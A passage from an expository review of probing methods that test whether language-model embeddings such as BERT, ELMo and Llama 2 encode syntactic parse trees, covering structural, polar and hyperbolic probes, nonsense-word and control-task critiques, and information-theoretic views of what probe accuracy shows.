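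Two is also the smallest power that works for every tree. If the distance between two words, raised to the power p, must equal the number of links between them in the tree, then linked words are at distance 1 and two dependents of the same verb are at distance 2^(1/p). But among k points at distance 1 from a centre, some pair is always at most √(2k/(k − 1)) apart, which is 1.73 for three points and 1.58 for five, and approaches 1.41 as k grows. With p = 1.5, the required distance is 1.59, so a verb with five dependents is already impossible. With p = 2, it is √2, or 1.41, which works for any number of dependents if each is placed in a direction perpendicular to the others. Powers above 2 also work, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

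A model could encode a parse tree without reserving an axis for every link by giving each word its head's vector plus a random step of about unit length. This works because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the entries of the steps are normally distributed, the squared distance between words m links apart averages m, with a typical error of m√(2/d) in d dimensions. For four links, this error is about 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.71 in 64.

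The theorem explains why squared distances suit trees, but it doesn't show that a language model's word vectors would have this arrangement. Hewitt and Manning had chosen squared distances because they worked better. Squaring affects only which B the fitting produces. Once B is fixed, it doesn't change the spanning tree, because it keeps the distances in the same order.

### How much of the tree the probes recover

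Hewitt and Manning fitted and tested their probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text. Besides UUAS, the table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true distances (1 is perfect) and the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe identifies the root.

| Embeddings | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
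| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of layer 0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Randomly initialised network on layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The first four rows are baselines. The chain links every word to the next one and gets nearly half the links right, because many English words depend on a neighbour. ELMo's layer 0 does worse than the chain because it has no information about position. Two occurrences of "the" have identical vectors there, so the spanning tree links them to each other. The weighted average adds some context by mixing in the other words' vectors, with a weight that halves for each additional word of distance.

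The most informative baseline is a network with the same architecture as ELMo's first contextual layer, which takes the same trained word vectors as input but whose own weights are left random. It scores 59.8, mostly through simple departures from the chain. That score is a better starting point than zero for measuring what training the contextual layers contributes, which leaves 17 points for ELMo and almost 23 for BERT large. The root scores need a similar correction, since the probe already identifies the root more than half the time from word vectors without context, presumably because the root is usually a verb.

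The scores peak in the middle layers. They also stop improving once B has 64 to 128 rows, although the embeddings have 768 or 1,024 entries, so the tree information fits in a fairly small subspace. Coenen and colleagues' construction can fit the exact tree of any one sentence of up to 65 words in 64 dimensions. This doesn't explain why the scores level off at 64 to 128 rows, because the same B has to work for all sentences.

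*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives a handful of chosen examples, not a systematic test, in which several plural nouns come between a singular subject and its verb. In BERT large, the distance between subject and verb stayed small even when the verb was wrongly plural, so the closeness doesn't seem to come from matching singular with singular. But the trees also contained mistakes no parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb.

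The distances also differ from those in the ideal arrangement. Linked words should have a squared distance of 1, but Coenen and colleagues found averages in BERT large from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. They take the consistency of these differences to mean that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks. In the ideal arrangement, one matrix could also predict both distance and depth without losing accuracy, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments, using one matrix for both lowered the UUAS for BERT base from 79.8 to 73.8.

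A spanning tree can be correct even when the distances are inaccurate, because it depends only on which distances are smaller than which. The link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was eaten", was among those with an average of about 2.5. Yet when Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each relation separately in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, this link was among those recovered most reliably in BERT base. The least reliable included adverbial clauses, such as the link from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", for which Coenen and colleagues had found an average of only about 1.2. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries in the test material. A single UUAS figure doesn't show this variation, and most of the links it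 counts belong to a few very common types.

The method has changed little since 2019. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still fits a matrix with 64 rows to squared distances, separately for each layer. Larger models have not produced clearer trees either. Vigneaux and colleagues applied the same probe to five models and got the best result from BERT base, 3 points ahead of the far larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters). GPT-2 peaked at 77.6. They fitted only one probe at each point in a model, so it is unclear how much a score would vary between fittings. They also note that no one has yet proven that the models rely on the structure the probe detects. Testing that requires editing the tree inside a running model.

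### Angles for the type of link

The structural probe can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because the two trees have the same shape. The depth probe would identify the verb as the root in both, but wouldn't show which noun is the subject. In the worked example, however, the step from "chased" to "cat" was (1, 0, 0) and the step to "mice" was (0, 1, 0). If all subjects lay in one direction from their verbs and all objects in another, the vectors would also encode the type of each link. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) traces this idea to Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) and mentions it as a possible reason for the tree geometry.

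Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe to test it. Their polar probe reads the existence of a link from a distance, as before, and its type and direction from an angle. Let s = h_i − h_j be the difference between two linked words. The probe is a single matrix B that minimises

L_S + λ L_A

where L_S is the structural probe's error, averaged over word pairs, and L_A is the average, over pairs of links s and s′, of

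(cos(Bs, Bs′) − same(s, s′))²

Here same(s, s′) is 1 if the two links are of the same type and 0 otherwise. The second term pushes links of the same type towards alignment and links of different types towards right angles. The weight λ was 10.

To classify a new link, they average the vectors Bs of each type in the training data and choose the type whose average has the largest absolute cosine with the new link's vector. The sign of the cosine indicates which word is the head. With the invented vectors, "cat" minus "chased" is (1, 0, 0), and "chased" minus "cat" is (−1, 0, 0). Both have an absolute cosine of 1 with the subject direction, but their cosines have opposite signs.

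The test sentences for the polar probe came from blogs, emails, reviews and other web text. One measure was the AUC, the probability that two links of the same type have a higher cosine than two links of different types. Guessing gives 50%. The polar probe averaged 95%, compared with 74% for the structural probe, 80% for the raw embeddings and 50% for a polar probe on a randomly initialised language model.

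The polar probe was expected to beat the structural probe, since only the polar probe learns from labels for link types. The 80% for raw embeddings is more informative. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute it to words of the same part of speech lying close together, which makes noun-to-verb differences somewhat similar before any probe is fitted. The random baseline is also weaker than the 2019 one, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layer that adds context. A randomly initialised language model presumably has random word vectors too, so the comparison doesn't separate the contribution of the words from that of their context.

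The labelled attachment score, or LAS, is stricter than UUAS and counts a link only if its type and direction are also right. All three models in the main comparison peaked at layer 16, with scores of 70.2 for BERT large, 62.9 for Llama 2 7B and 60.6 for Mistral 7B. On Llama 2, the polar probe's LAS was around 90% higher than the structural probe's across the layers, while its UUAS was about the same. The probe worked best with 128 dimensions. BERT scored highest despite being the oldest and smallest of the three models, although the paper describes the code as increasingly precise in the latest models. BERT may have an advantage because its vector for each word can use the words on both sides, whereas Llama 2 and Mistral compute the vector for "the" before processing the noun that follows.

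The probe's two goals conflict whenever a relation occurs twice in a sentence. In "the cat chased the mice", both articles should lie in the same direction from their nouns. If that direction is the third axis, the first "the" is at (1, 0, 1) and the second at (0, 1, 1). Their squared distance is 2, but they are four links apart. The exact construction would put them on different axes, but then their directions couldn't be used to identify both as articles. The spanning tree is correct either way, because each pair of linked words is still at distance 1 and every other pair is at 2 or more. This may be why adding the angles left UUAS intact, and it means an unchanged UUAS doesn't show that the longer distances were preserved.

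### Curved space and other trees

Chen and colleagues questioned whether flat space is the right setting. In a tree where every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles at each level, but the volume of a ball in flat space grows only as a fixed power of its radius. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, volume grows exponentially, which leaves room for all the branches. Their probe maps each embedding linearly to 64 dimensions and then into the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. The squared distance between two words in the ball has to match their distance in the tree.

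The hyperbolic probe raised the UUAS from 79.8 to 83.7 for layer 7 of BERT base and from 81.7 to 85.9 for layer 16 of BERT large. The gains were larger for long sentences and for probes with few dimensions, where crowding should matter most. When Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the scores approached those of the flat probe. The hyperbolic probe did slightly worse than the flat one on two baselines, the chain (45.7 against 48.9) and ELMo's layer 0 (25.8 against 26.8), which suggests that it isn't simply better at learning to parse. But the main comparison leaves out the randomly initialised network, the strongest of the 2019 baselines. The better fit shows that a curved map extracts more of the tree than a linear one, but Chen and colleagues say they can't conclude that BERT's syntactic subspace is hyperbolic.

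Hewitt and Manning suggested using the same method to look for other kinds of graph. *H-Probes* (2026) applies distance and depth probes to hierarchies outside grammar, including those in the reasoning that two 14-billion-parameter models write when solving GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the reasoning model, the best correlations with the true values were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Both were above the shuffled-label baselines but weaker than on artificial tree-traversal tasks. The distance correlation is also far below the 0.8 or more that the 2019 probes reached on parse trees, though the two studies use different correlation measures.

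### The order in which layers build the tree

A score for each layer shows where the tree is clearest but not which parts of it appear first. Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) studied this order in *Derivational Probing* by separating the upper part of the tree, the links between the root verb and its direct dependents, from the lower parts, the links within phrases such as the subject. In "the concert caused a major stir", the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" belong to the upper part, and the link from "concert" to "the" belongs to the subject phrase.

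For each part, they compute an expected layer. Let S(ℓ) be the UUAS of a probe that can draw on a weighted average of layers 0 to ℓ. The expected layer is then

Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1))

which averages the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer adds to the score. For instance, suppose the score for the subject phrase goes from 50 at layer 0 to 90 at layer 1 and 100 at layer 2. Layer 1 adds 40 points and layer 2 adds 10, so the expected layer is (40×1 + 10×2)/50 = 1.2. If the upper part goes from 20 to 30 to 90, its expected layer is (10×1 + 60×2)/70, or about 1.9, and the model builds the subject phrase first.

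The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, phrases emerged in earlier layers than the upper part of the tree. In GPT-2, all the parts emerged at about the same layer. The comparison is less natural for GPT-2 because its vector for a word can't reflect later words, and the method doesn't track how the tree develops from word to word.

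Someya and colleagues also tested whether the layer at which the tree forms matters for grammar, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT should give this a higher probability than the version with "avoids". When BERT base made a mistake, the upper part of the tree tended to have formed in earlier layers than usual, and when BERT large did, in later ones. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is an optimal range of layers for connecting the subject to the verb. However, this rests on only 16 errors in 1,000 sentences for BERT base and 17 for BERT large, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

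The bottom-up order itself is better supported, but it has another possible explanation. Links within a phrase usually span fewer words than links from the verb to its subject or object. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at recovering links between words that are far apart in the sentence. BERT may therefore be connecting nearby words first, whatever their place in the tree.

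## Whether syntax probes find syntax or its surface correlates

You could guess most of the parse tree of "the dog chewed the bone" without knowing any grammar. Neighbouring words often belong together, "the" usually goes with the next noun, and dogs chew bones. A structural probe might therefore recover much of the tree from embeddings that encoded only each word's position, its word class and the words it usually appears with, even if the model had not computed the sentence's structure.

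The two explanations predict different results for unusual sentences. In Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", "ideas" is the subject of "sleep" although ideas don't sleep. If a probe relies on surface cues, its score should fall when the words lose their meaning, when linked words move further apart, or when another noun comes between a subject and its verb.

### Nonsense words

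In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed meaning from parsed web sentences by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. They replaced a word only when they had a pseudoword of the right form. Function words, such as "the" and "from", and the word order stayed the same, so each nonsense sentence kept the syntax tree of the original. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

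They fitted two probes to ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. They scored the first, the structural probe, by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. The second, which they call the perceptron probe, uses the same kind of matrix but is fitted only to predict the links correctly, so they scored it by UUAS.

With the perceptron probe, the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than static word vectors combined with word positions. Those vectors contain no information about the other words in the sentence, so BERT's lead must come from context.

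The models kept less of their lead with the structural probe. One baseline ignores the words and links the positions most often linked in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over it shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. This baseline scores the same on both versions, so the correlations for BERT and RoBERTa fell by only 0.041 and 0.057, but that was more than half of each lead because the leads were small to begin with. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 for a baseline that links each word to the next.

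So the probes use word meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that a probe that had learned to extract syntax would do just as well on nonsense, but this standard seems too strict. In "they watch birds with binoculars", we know that "with binoculars" goes with "watch" only because we know what binoculars are for. In "they blick maves with plinds", nobody can tell whether the plinds go with the blicking or with the maves, yet only the answer inherited from the original sentence counts as correct, so even a perfect parser would lose points. The data used to fit the probes also contained no pseudowords. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes, and that judging the models would require fitting probes to nonsense sentences, for which there weren't enough pseudowords.

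The nonsense sentences also keep many clues to word class. "Plinds" has a plural ending, and "the" still signals that a noun is coming. The test therefore shows how much the probes depend on word meanings, but not on word classes.

Evidence from a far larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, has the same limit. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". They then checked whether sentences whose representations are close together in one half of the collection have partners that are close together in the other half. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (nearest neighbours always match), the result was above 0.7 in every layer when they compared the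 last six tokens in order.

To remove meaning, they averaged the vectors of each sentence's translations into six languages and subtracted the component of the sentence's vector along that average. The similarity between the paired sentences hardly changed, so the model encodes much of a sentence's form independently of its meaning. But "form" here means the sequence of word classes, so "I ate the mango with a spoon" counts as having the same syntax as "I liked the twist in the plot", even though "with a spoon" modifies "ate" and "in the plot" modifies "twist".

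### Distance and distracting nouns

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, kept the words ordinary and varied the structure. They fitted structural probes and polar probes, which also use angles, to web text, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT large. They then tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences of these types:

- adverbs before the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves"
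- prepositional phrases after the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- clauses inside clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- clauses that follow one another, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

The score was the share of sentences in which the probe's spanning tree linked the subject to its verb. When adverbs separated the two, a distance of three words reduced this share by about 40 percentage points. Nesting had a similar effect even when the subject and verb were neighbours. In natural text, for words attached ten levels down in the tree, the probes did no better than the untransformed vectors. When distance and depth had opposite effects, distance mattered more. In the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the fox, "fox" and "protects" form the deepest subject–verb pair but also the closest one,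 and the probes found such pairs more easily than the outer ones.

A word's predictability in context hardly affected the probes' accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that the probes rely mainly on typical word pairs, because such probes should have more trouble finding links to unexpected words. The result is compatible with the drop in accuracy on nonsense words, because an unexpected word is still familiar and has an embedding that reflects its meaning and word class.

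The polar probe often made mistakes when a prepositional phrase came between a subject and its verb. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the subject of "moves" is "mouse", but the nearest noun is "cat". The probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and incorrect trees outnumbered correct ones. It made more mistakes when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could agree with the verb, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. People make more agreement errors under similar conditions, but they don't usually misread a sentence this simple. BERT was somewhat less affected than the models that process text only from left to right. This fits the hand-picked examples from 2019 in which BERT large placed a subject close to its verb despite several nouns between them, but those examples made the result look more reliable than it is.

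The probes' preference for nearby words may come from how they were fitted. In the web text, links between neighbours are by far the most common, so a matrix that favours closeness does well on average. A probe fitted to more long-distance links might recover more of them from the same embeddings. On natural text, the probes found links much more accurately than the untransformed vectors or a baseline that linked words by closeness alone, so the preference doesn't account for their whole score.

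### Easy and hard relations

If probes detected grammatical relations as such, it shouldn't matter much which words a relation usually connects. Vigneaux and colleagues tested this using the share of links that the probe recovers in each of 42 relations. Fixed expressions such as "as well as" were near the top, like passive auxiliaries, and objects did better than subjects. For BERT base, three properties explained 74% of the variance between relations, according to the fitted formula

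score = 1.045 − 0.252 L + 0.163 S − 0.082 D

Here L is the average logarithm of the distance between the two words, S is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and D measures how diverse the relation's heads are. Doubling all the distances lowers the predicted score by 0.252 × ln 2, or about 17 percentage points. S has a positive coefficient because, for a given average, a relation with more varied distances has more short links.

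Diversity is an entropy that takes similarity into account:

D = −Σ p(x) log₂ [Σ Z(x, y) p(y)]

The outer sum runs over all heads x and the inner sum over all heads y. Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the cosine between the static embeddings of x and y, with negative values set to 0. If a relation has two equally common heads with a cosine of 0, D is 1. If their cosine is 0.8, as it might be for two verbs of eating, D is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15. Each additional unit of D lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

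Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a measure of how far the models fall short of an abstract representation of syntax. The effects of distance and head diversity appeared in all five models they tested, including GPT-J. However, a regression over 42 relations can't establish that head diversity causes the difficulty. For example, the link between "and" and the phrase it coordinates can have a noun, a verb or an adjective as its head, so it may also be harder for grammatical reasons.

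The explanation from distance doesn't fit links between a verb and a clause that serves as its complement. In "I think he needs cookies", the clause "he needs cookies" is the complement of "think", so the link runs from "think" to "needs". These links span the widest range of distances in the newspaper text, and the probe on BERT base recovered them about as well at long distances as at short ones.

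Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. This model could learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence, but not how those words are arranged. Its best UUAS was 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT base. Fixed expressions went from being among the easiest relations to recover to being among the hardest, and average distance no longer predicted the scores. This suggests that information about which words occur together is not enough to produce the tree.

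The shuffled model's score of 9.3 is suspiciously low, though. It is about what guessing would give, since a random tree over a sentence of n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 10% for 20 words. ELMo's layer 0 scored 26.8 on the same collection of newspaper text, even though its vectors contain no information about word order either. The shuffled model scored lower than that at every layer, including the one before any context is added. The lack of word order in training doesn't obviously explain this, so part of the gap may come from another difference between the models or from a poor fit of the probe.

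### Which tree, and which score

All of these tests treat the annotated tree as the correct one, but linguists disagree about how to draw trees. For "the dog has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used annotation scheme, makes "chased" the root and links it directly to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes "has" the root, and links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

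Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, fitted probes to UD and SUD trees in 13 languages, combining distance and depth to get directed links. With multilingual BERT, the probes averaged 3 points higher on UD than on SUD in layer 7, and 4 points higher with a weighted average of the layers. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but the probes did better on SUD in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

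The likely reason is that UD's trees are shallower. The longest path from the root averages 4.2 links in UD and 5.9 in SUD, and UD's advantage was larger in languages where SUD increased the height of the trees more (a correlation of 0.82). UD's links are slightly longer in words, averaging 3.14 against 3.00, so a bias towards nearby words can't explain its lead. Another possibility is that UD benefits from word meaning, since it connects content words such as "chased" and "room" directly.

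When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers that could adjust BERT's weights, the parsers recovered 89.9% of the links in UD trees and 89.6% in SUD trees, so SUD trees aren't harder to learn in general. The difference in probe scores between the schemes therefore depends on using a linear map on fixed embeddings. A high probe score shows that the embeddings suit a certain way of drawing trees, but they may suit another nearly as well.

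The choice of score matters too. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the structural probe with the perceptron probe from the nonsense-word test, a parser that uses the same matrix B and differs only in the error it is trained to minimise. For each sentence, that error is the total predicted distance along the links of the true tree minus the total along the links of the minimum spanning tree, so it is 0 whenever the two trees are the same.

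The structural probe has to match every distance, while the parser only has to place linked words closer together than unlinked ones. For "the cat chased mice", suppose the predicted distance is 1 for each of the three true links and 2 for every other pair of words. Both totals are then 3, so the parser's error is 0. The structural probe would still have an error with these predictions, because "the" and "mice" are three links apart, not two.

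On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues converted both sets of predictions into trees and measured distances along those trees, the average difference in correlation was only 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS, which is better understood, and ask anyone who proposes a new score to justify it. Their result also makes the nonsense-word findings easier to interpret. BERT kept a large lead in recovering links but only a small one in recovering all the distances, so how much syntax appears to remain depends on the score used.

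### What surface cues still explain

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles and coded the outcomes of 147 probing-based studies. Of those studies, 85% recovered syntactic information from the embeddings. The reviewers note that publication bias may have raised this figure. It also doesn't distinguish between recovering syntax and recovering something that usually accompanies it.

Another of the review's findings makes the 85% less convincing. When researchers test a model's output by checking whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, median accuracy is above 85% for all kinds of agreement but below 75% for several topics that involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. The success rate of probing doesn't clearly differ between topics, so it doesn't seem to track how well models handle the grammar. BERT and its variants also account for 58% of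 all results, and 69% of the articles cover only English. BERT may be a favourable case, because the left-to-right models were more easily misled by a distracting noun.

Word order alone can't explain the probes' success, since in ordinary text they recover many more links than baselines that use only word positions. The probes probably also use typical word pairs, because their scores fall when the words are nonsense, but BERT keeps much of its lead in recovering links without those pairs. The most serious remaining alternative explanation is that the probes use word class and closeness, linking a verb to a nearby noun that could agree with it. In "The mouse by the cat moves", this rule would link "moves" to "cat", while grammar links it to "mouse". The probe usually links it to both nouns, which neither predicts. The rule also doesn't explain why the link from "think" to "needs" is as easy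 to recover over long distances as over short ones.

A rule based only on the order of word classes would give the same tree to any two sentences with the same word classes in the same order. If two such sentences have different trees and a probe gets both right, it can't be using only this rule. But in pairs such as "the mango with a spoon" and "the twist in the plot", the meaning of the words determines the tree, so the probe might be relying on meaning instead.

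## What a probe's accuracy can show

A probe that recovers parse trees may be relying on word classes, closeness or meaning instead of grammar. Similar doubts arise for any property P that researchers probe for, and they are easier to examine if we write out the usual inference:

1. A probe predicts P from the embeddings.
2. The probe could not have done this by itself.
3. Nothing that merely accompanies P explains the probe's success.
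4. Therefore, the embeddings encode P.

A probe's high accuracy may be only slightly better than a simple baseline. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a probe to give each word in newspaper text one of 45 part-of-speech tags. It was 97.5% accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer and 93.7% accurate on layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, so context added less than 4 points. The differences between contextual layers can be so small that changing the random seed for the probe's training changes which layer scores higher. With one seed, the first contextual layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%. With another, the first scored 97.38% and the second 97.48%.

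### Arbitrary labels

A probe could get most part-of-speech tags right just by memorising each word's usual tag, such as noun for "dog". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise in this way. They drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Run", for example, might be labelled a preposition both where it is a verb and where it is a noun. They then trained a new probe of the same kind on these labels. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training text.

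Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They compared linear probes with small neural networks, which put one or two layers of non-linear units between the embedding and the answer. These are their results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
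| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with one layer of 1,000 units is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on the random ones, so nearly all of its extra capacity is for memorising. Reducing the 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe, but it didn't reliably help.

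In "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probes often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, whereas the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes detect the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combine them into a category that the embedding doesn't contain.

The choice of probe is less clear for parsing, where the task is to identify each word's head. The control task attaches every occurrence of a word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which compares two embeddings through a single matrix, scored 89.0% on the real heads and 82.4% on the arbitrary ones. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so it was more accurate on the real heads but had negative selectivity. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss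 some information about the tree, so researchers may sometimes prefer the larger probe.

A probe that can memorise random tags may not have memorised the real ones, so a selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that the embeddings account for only 26 of the 97 points. The control score also depends on the embeddings, not just the probe. The same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first contextual layer and 65.2% on the second, presumably because the word's identity is harder to recover from the second layer.

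In a more extreme case, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that prompts the language model for the label instead of attaching a classifier. The method predicted 74.48% of random tags correctly, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although an earlier test in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Embeddings contain information about which word they belong to, and the random labels depend only on the word.

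### Untrained networks

Researchers can also keep the real labels but use a language model with untrained layers. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through a network with random weights, the same kind of baseline that scored 59.8 on parse trees. A linear probe on this network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second contextual layer. By accuracy alone, training that layer seems to have contributed almost nothing to part-of-speech tagging.

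On the control task, the probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the untrained network, about 10 points more than on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relies more on word identity in the untrained network, while in the trained layer it has to use something ELMo has learned about parts of speech. This is plausible, but the scores don't show directly which information the probe used in either case. For finding heads, accuracy alone is enough to show a difference between the trained and untrained networks. The bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network, against 89.7% and 84.5% on ELMo's two contextual layers.

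### Does the sentence already contain the parse?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question of whether the embeddings encode a property or the probe has learned it. They take probing to be an attempt to measure mutual information, the number of bits that an embedding R provides about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

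H(T) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain we are about a label before seeing the embedding, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't calculate H(T | R) exactly, but every probe q gives an estimate that is never too low. This is its cross-entropy H_q(T | R), the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

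A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, whatever its size. If a large probe learns the task from the embeddings, the embeddings contained the necessary information. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and point out that a lookup table of words and tags is the ideal solution to a control task.

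This view has an awkward consequence for probing. BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence S and nothing else, and no computation on S can add information about its parse. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Suppose also that no two sentences get the same embeddings. We could then, in principle, work out the sentence from its embeddings, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two sides are equal. An exact collision is extremely unlikely if we ignore rounding, because sentences form a countable set while the possible vectors form a continuum. BERT's embeddings therefore contain exactly as much information about the parse as the sentence does.

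Nothing in this argument depends on training. A randomly initialised network would almost certainly give different sentences different vectors, and layer 0 already does. Measured by mutual information, every layer of BERT and every layer of an untrained copy contain the same amount of syntax. As Pimentel and colleagues put it, perfect probes would tell us about the language and nothing about the embeddings. (For a single word's embedding, the argument works for BERT but not for GPT-2, in which the first word has the same vector whatever follows it.)

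They also ran the comparison with real probes, on multilingual BERT and on fastText, a set of static embeddings. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context removed only another 0.16 bits per word. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText. In Turkish it did worse, leaving 0.36 bits of uncertainty compared with 0.23 for fastText.

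The Turkish result can't reflect a true difference in mutual information, because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is and so contains at least as much information as the word's static embedding. The probe, though the best of 50, failed to extract all the information from a limited amount of text. Real probes therefore partly measure how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction precisely and study that instead.

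### Measuring ease of extraction

An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but you can't use it without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and define information relative to a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_𝒱(Y | X) be the lowest cross-entropy that any member of 𝒱 can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_𝒱(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is

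I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, 𝒱-information is the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, computation can increase 𝒱-information, just as decrypting a message makes it usable.

For example, the colour of an Othello disc depends on the product of m (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is). Suppose all four combinations are equally common and a layer stores m and t as two separate entries. A logistic-regression probe then reaches its lowest cross-entropy by giving every disc a 50% chance of being black, so the layer contains 0 bits of linearly usable information about colour. An unrestricted probe can multiply m by t and get the full 1 bit. If the next layer adds the product as a third entry, the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information between the layer and the colour stays at 1 bit.

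This definition eases much of the disagreement about probe size. A linear probe and a large network measure the information usable by different families of probes, and a researcher has to say which family matters and why. One reason to care about linear probes is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022. A large probe may carry out several further steps that the language model never takes.

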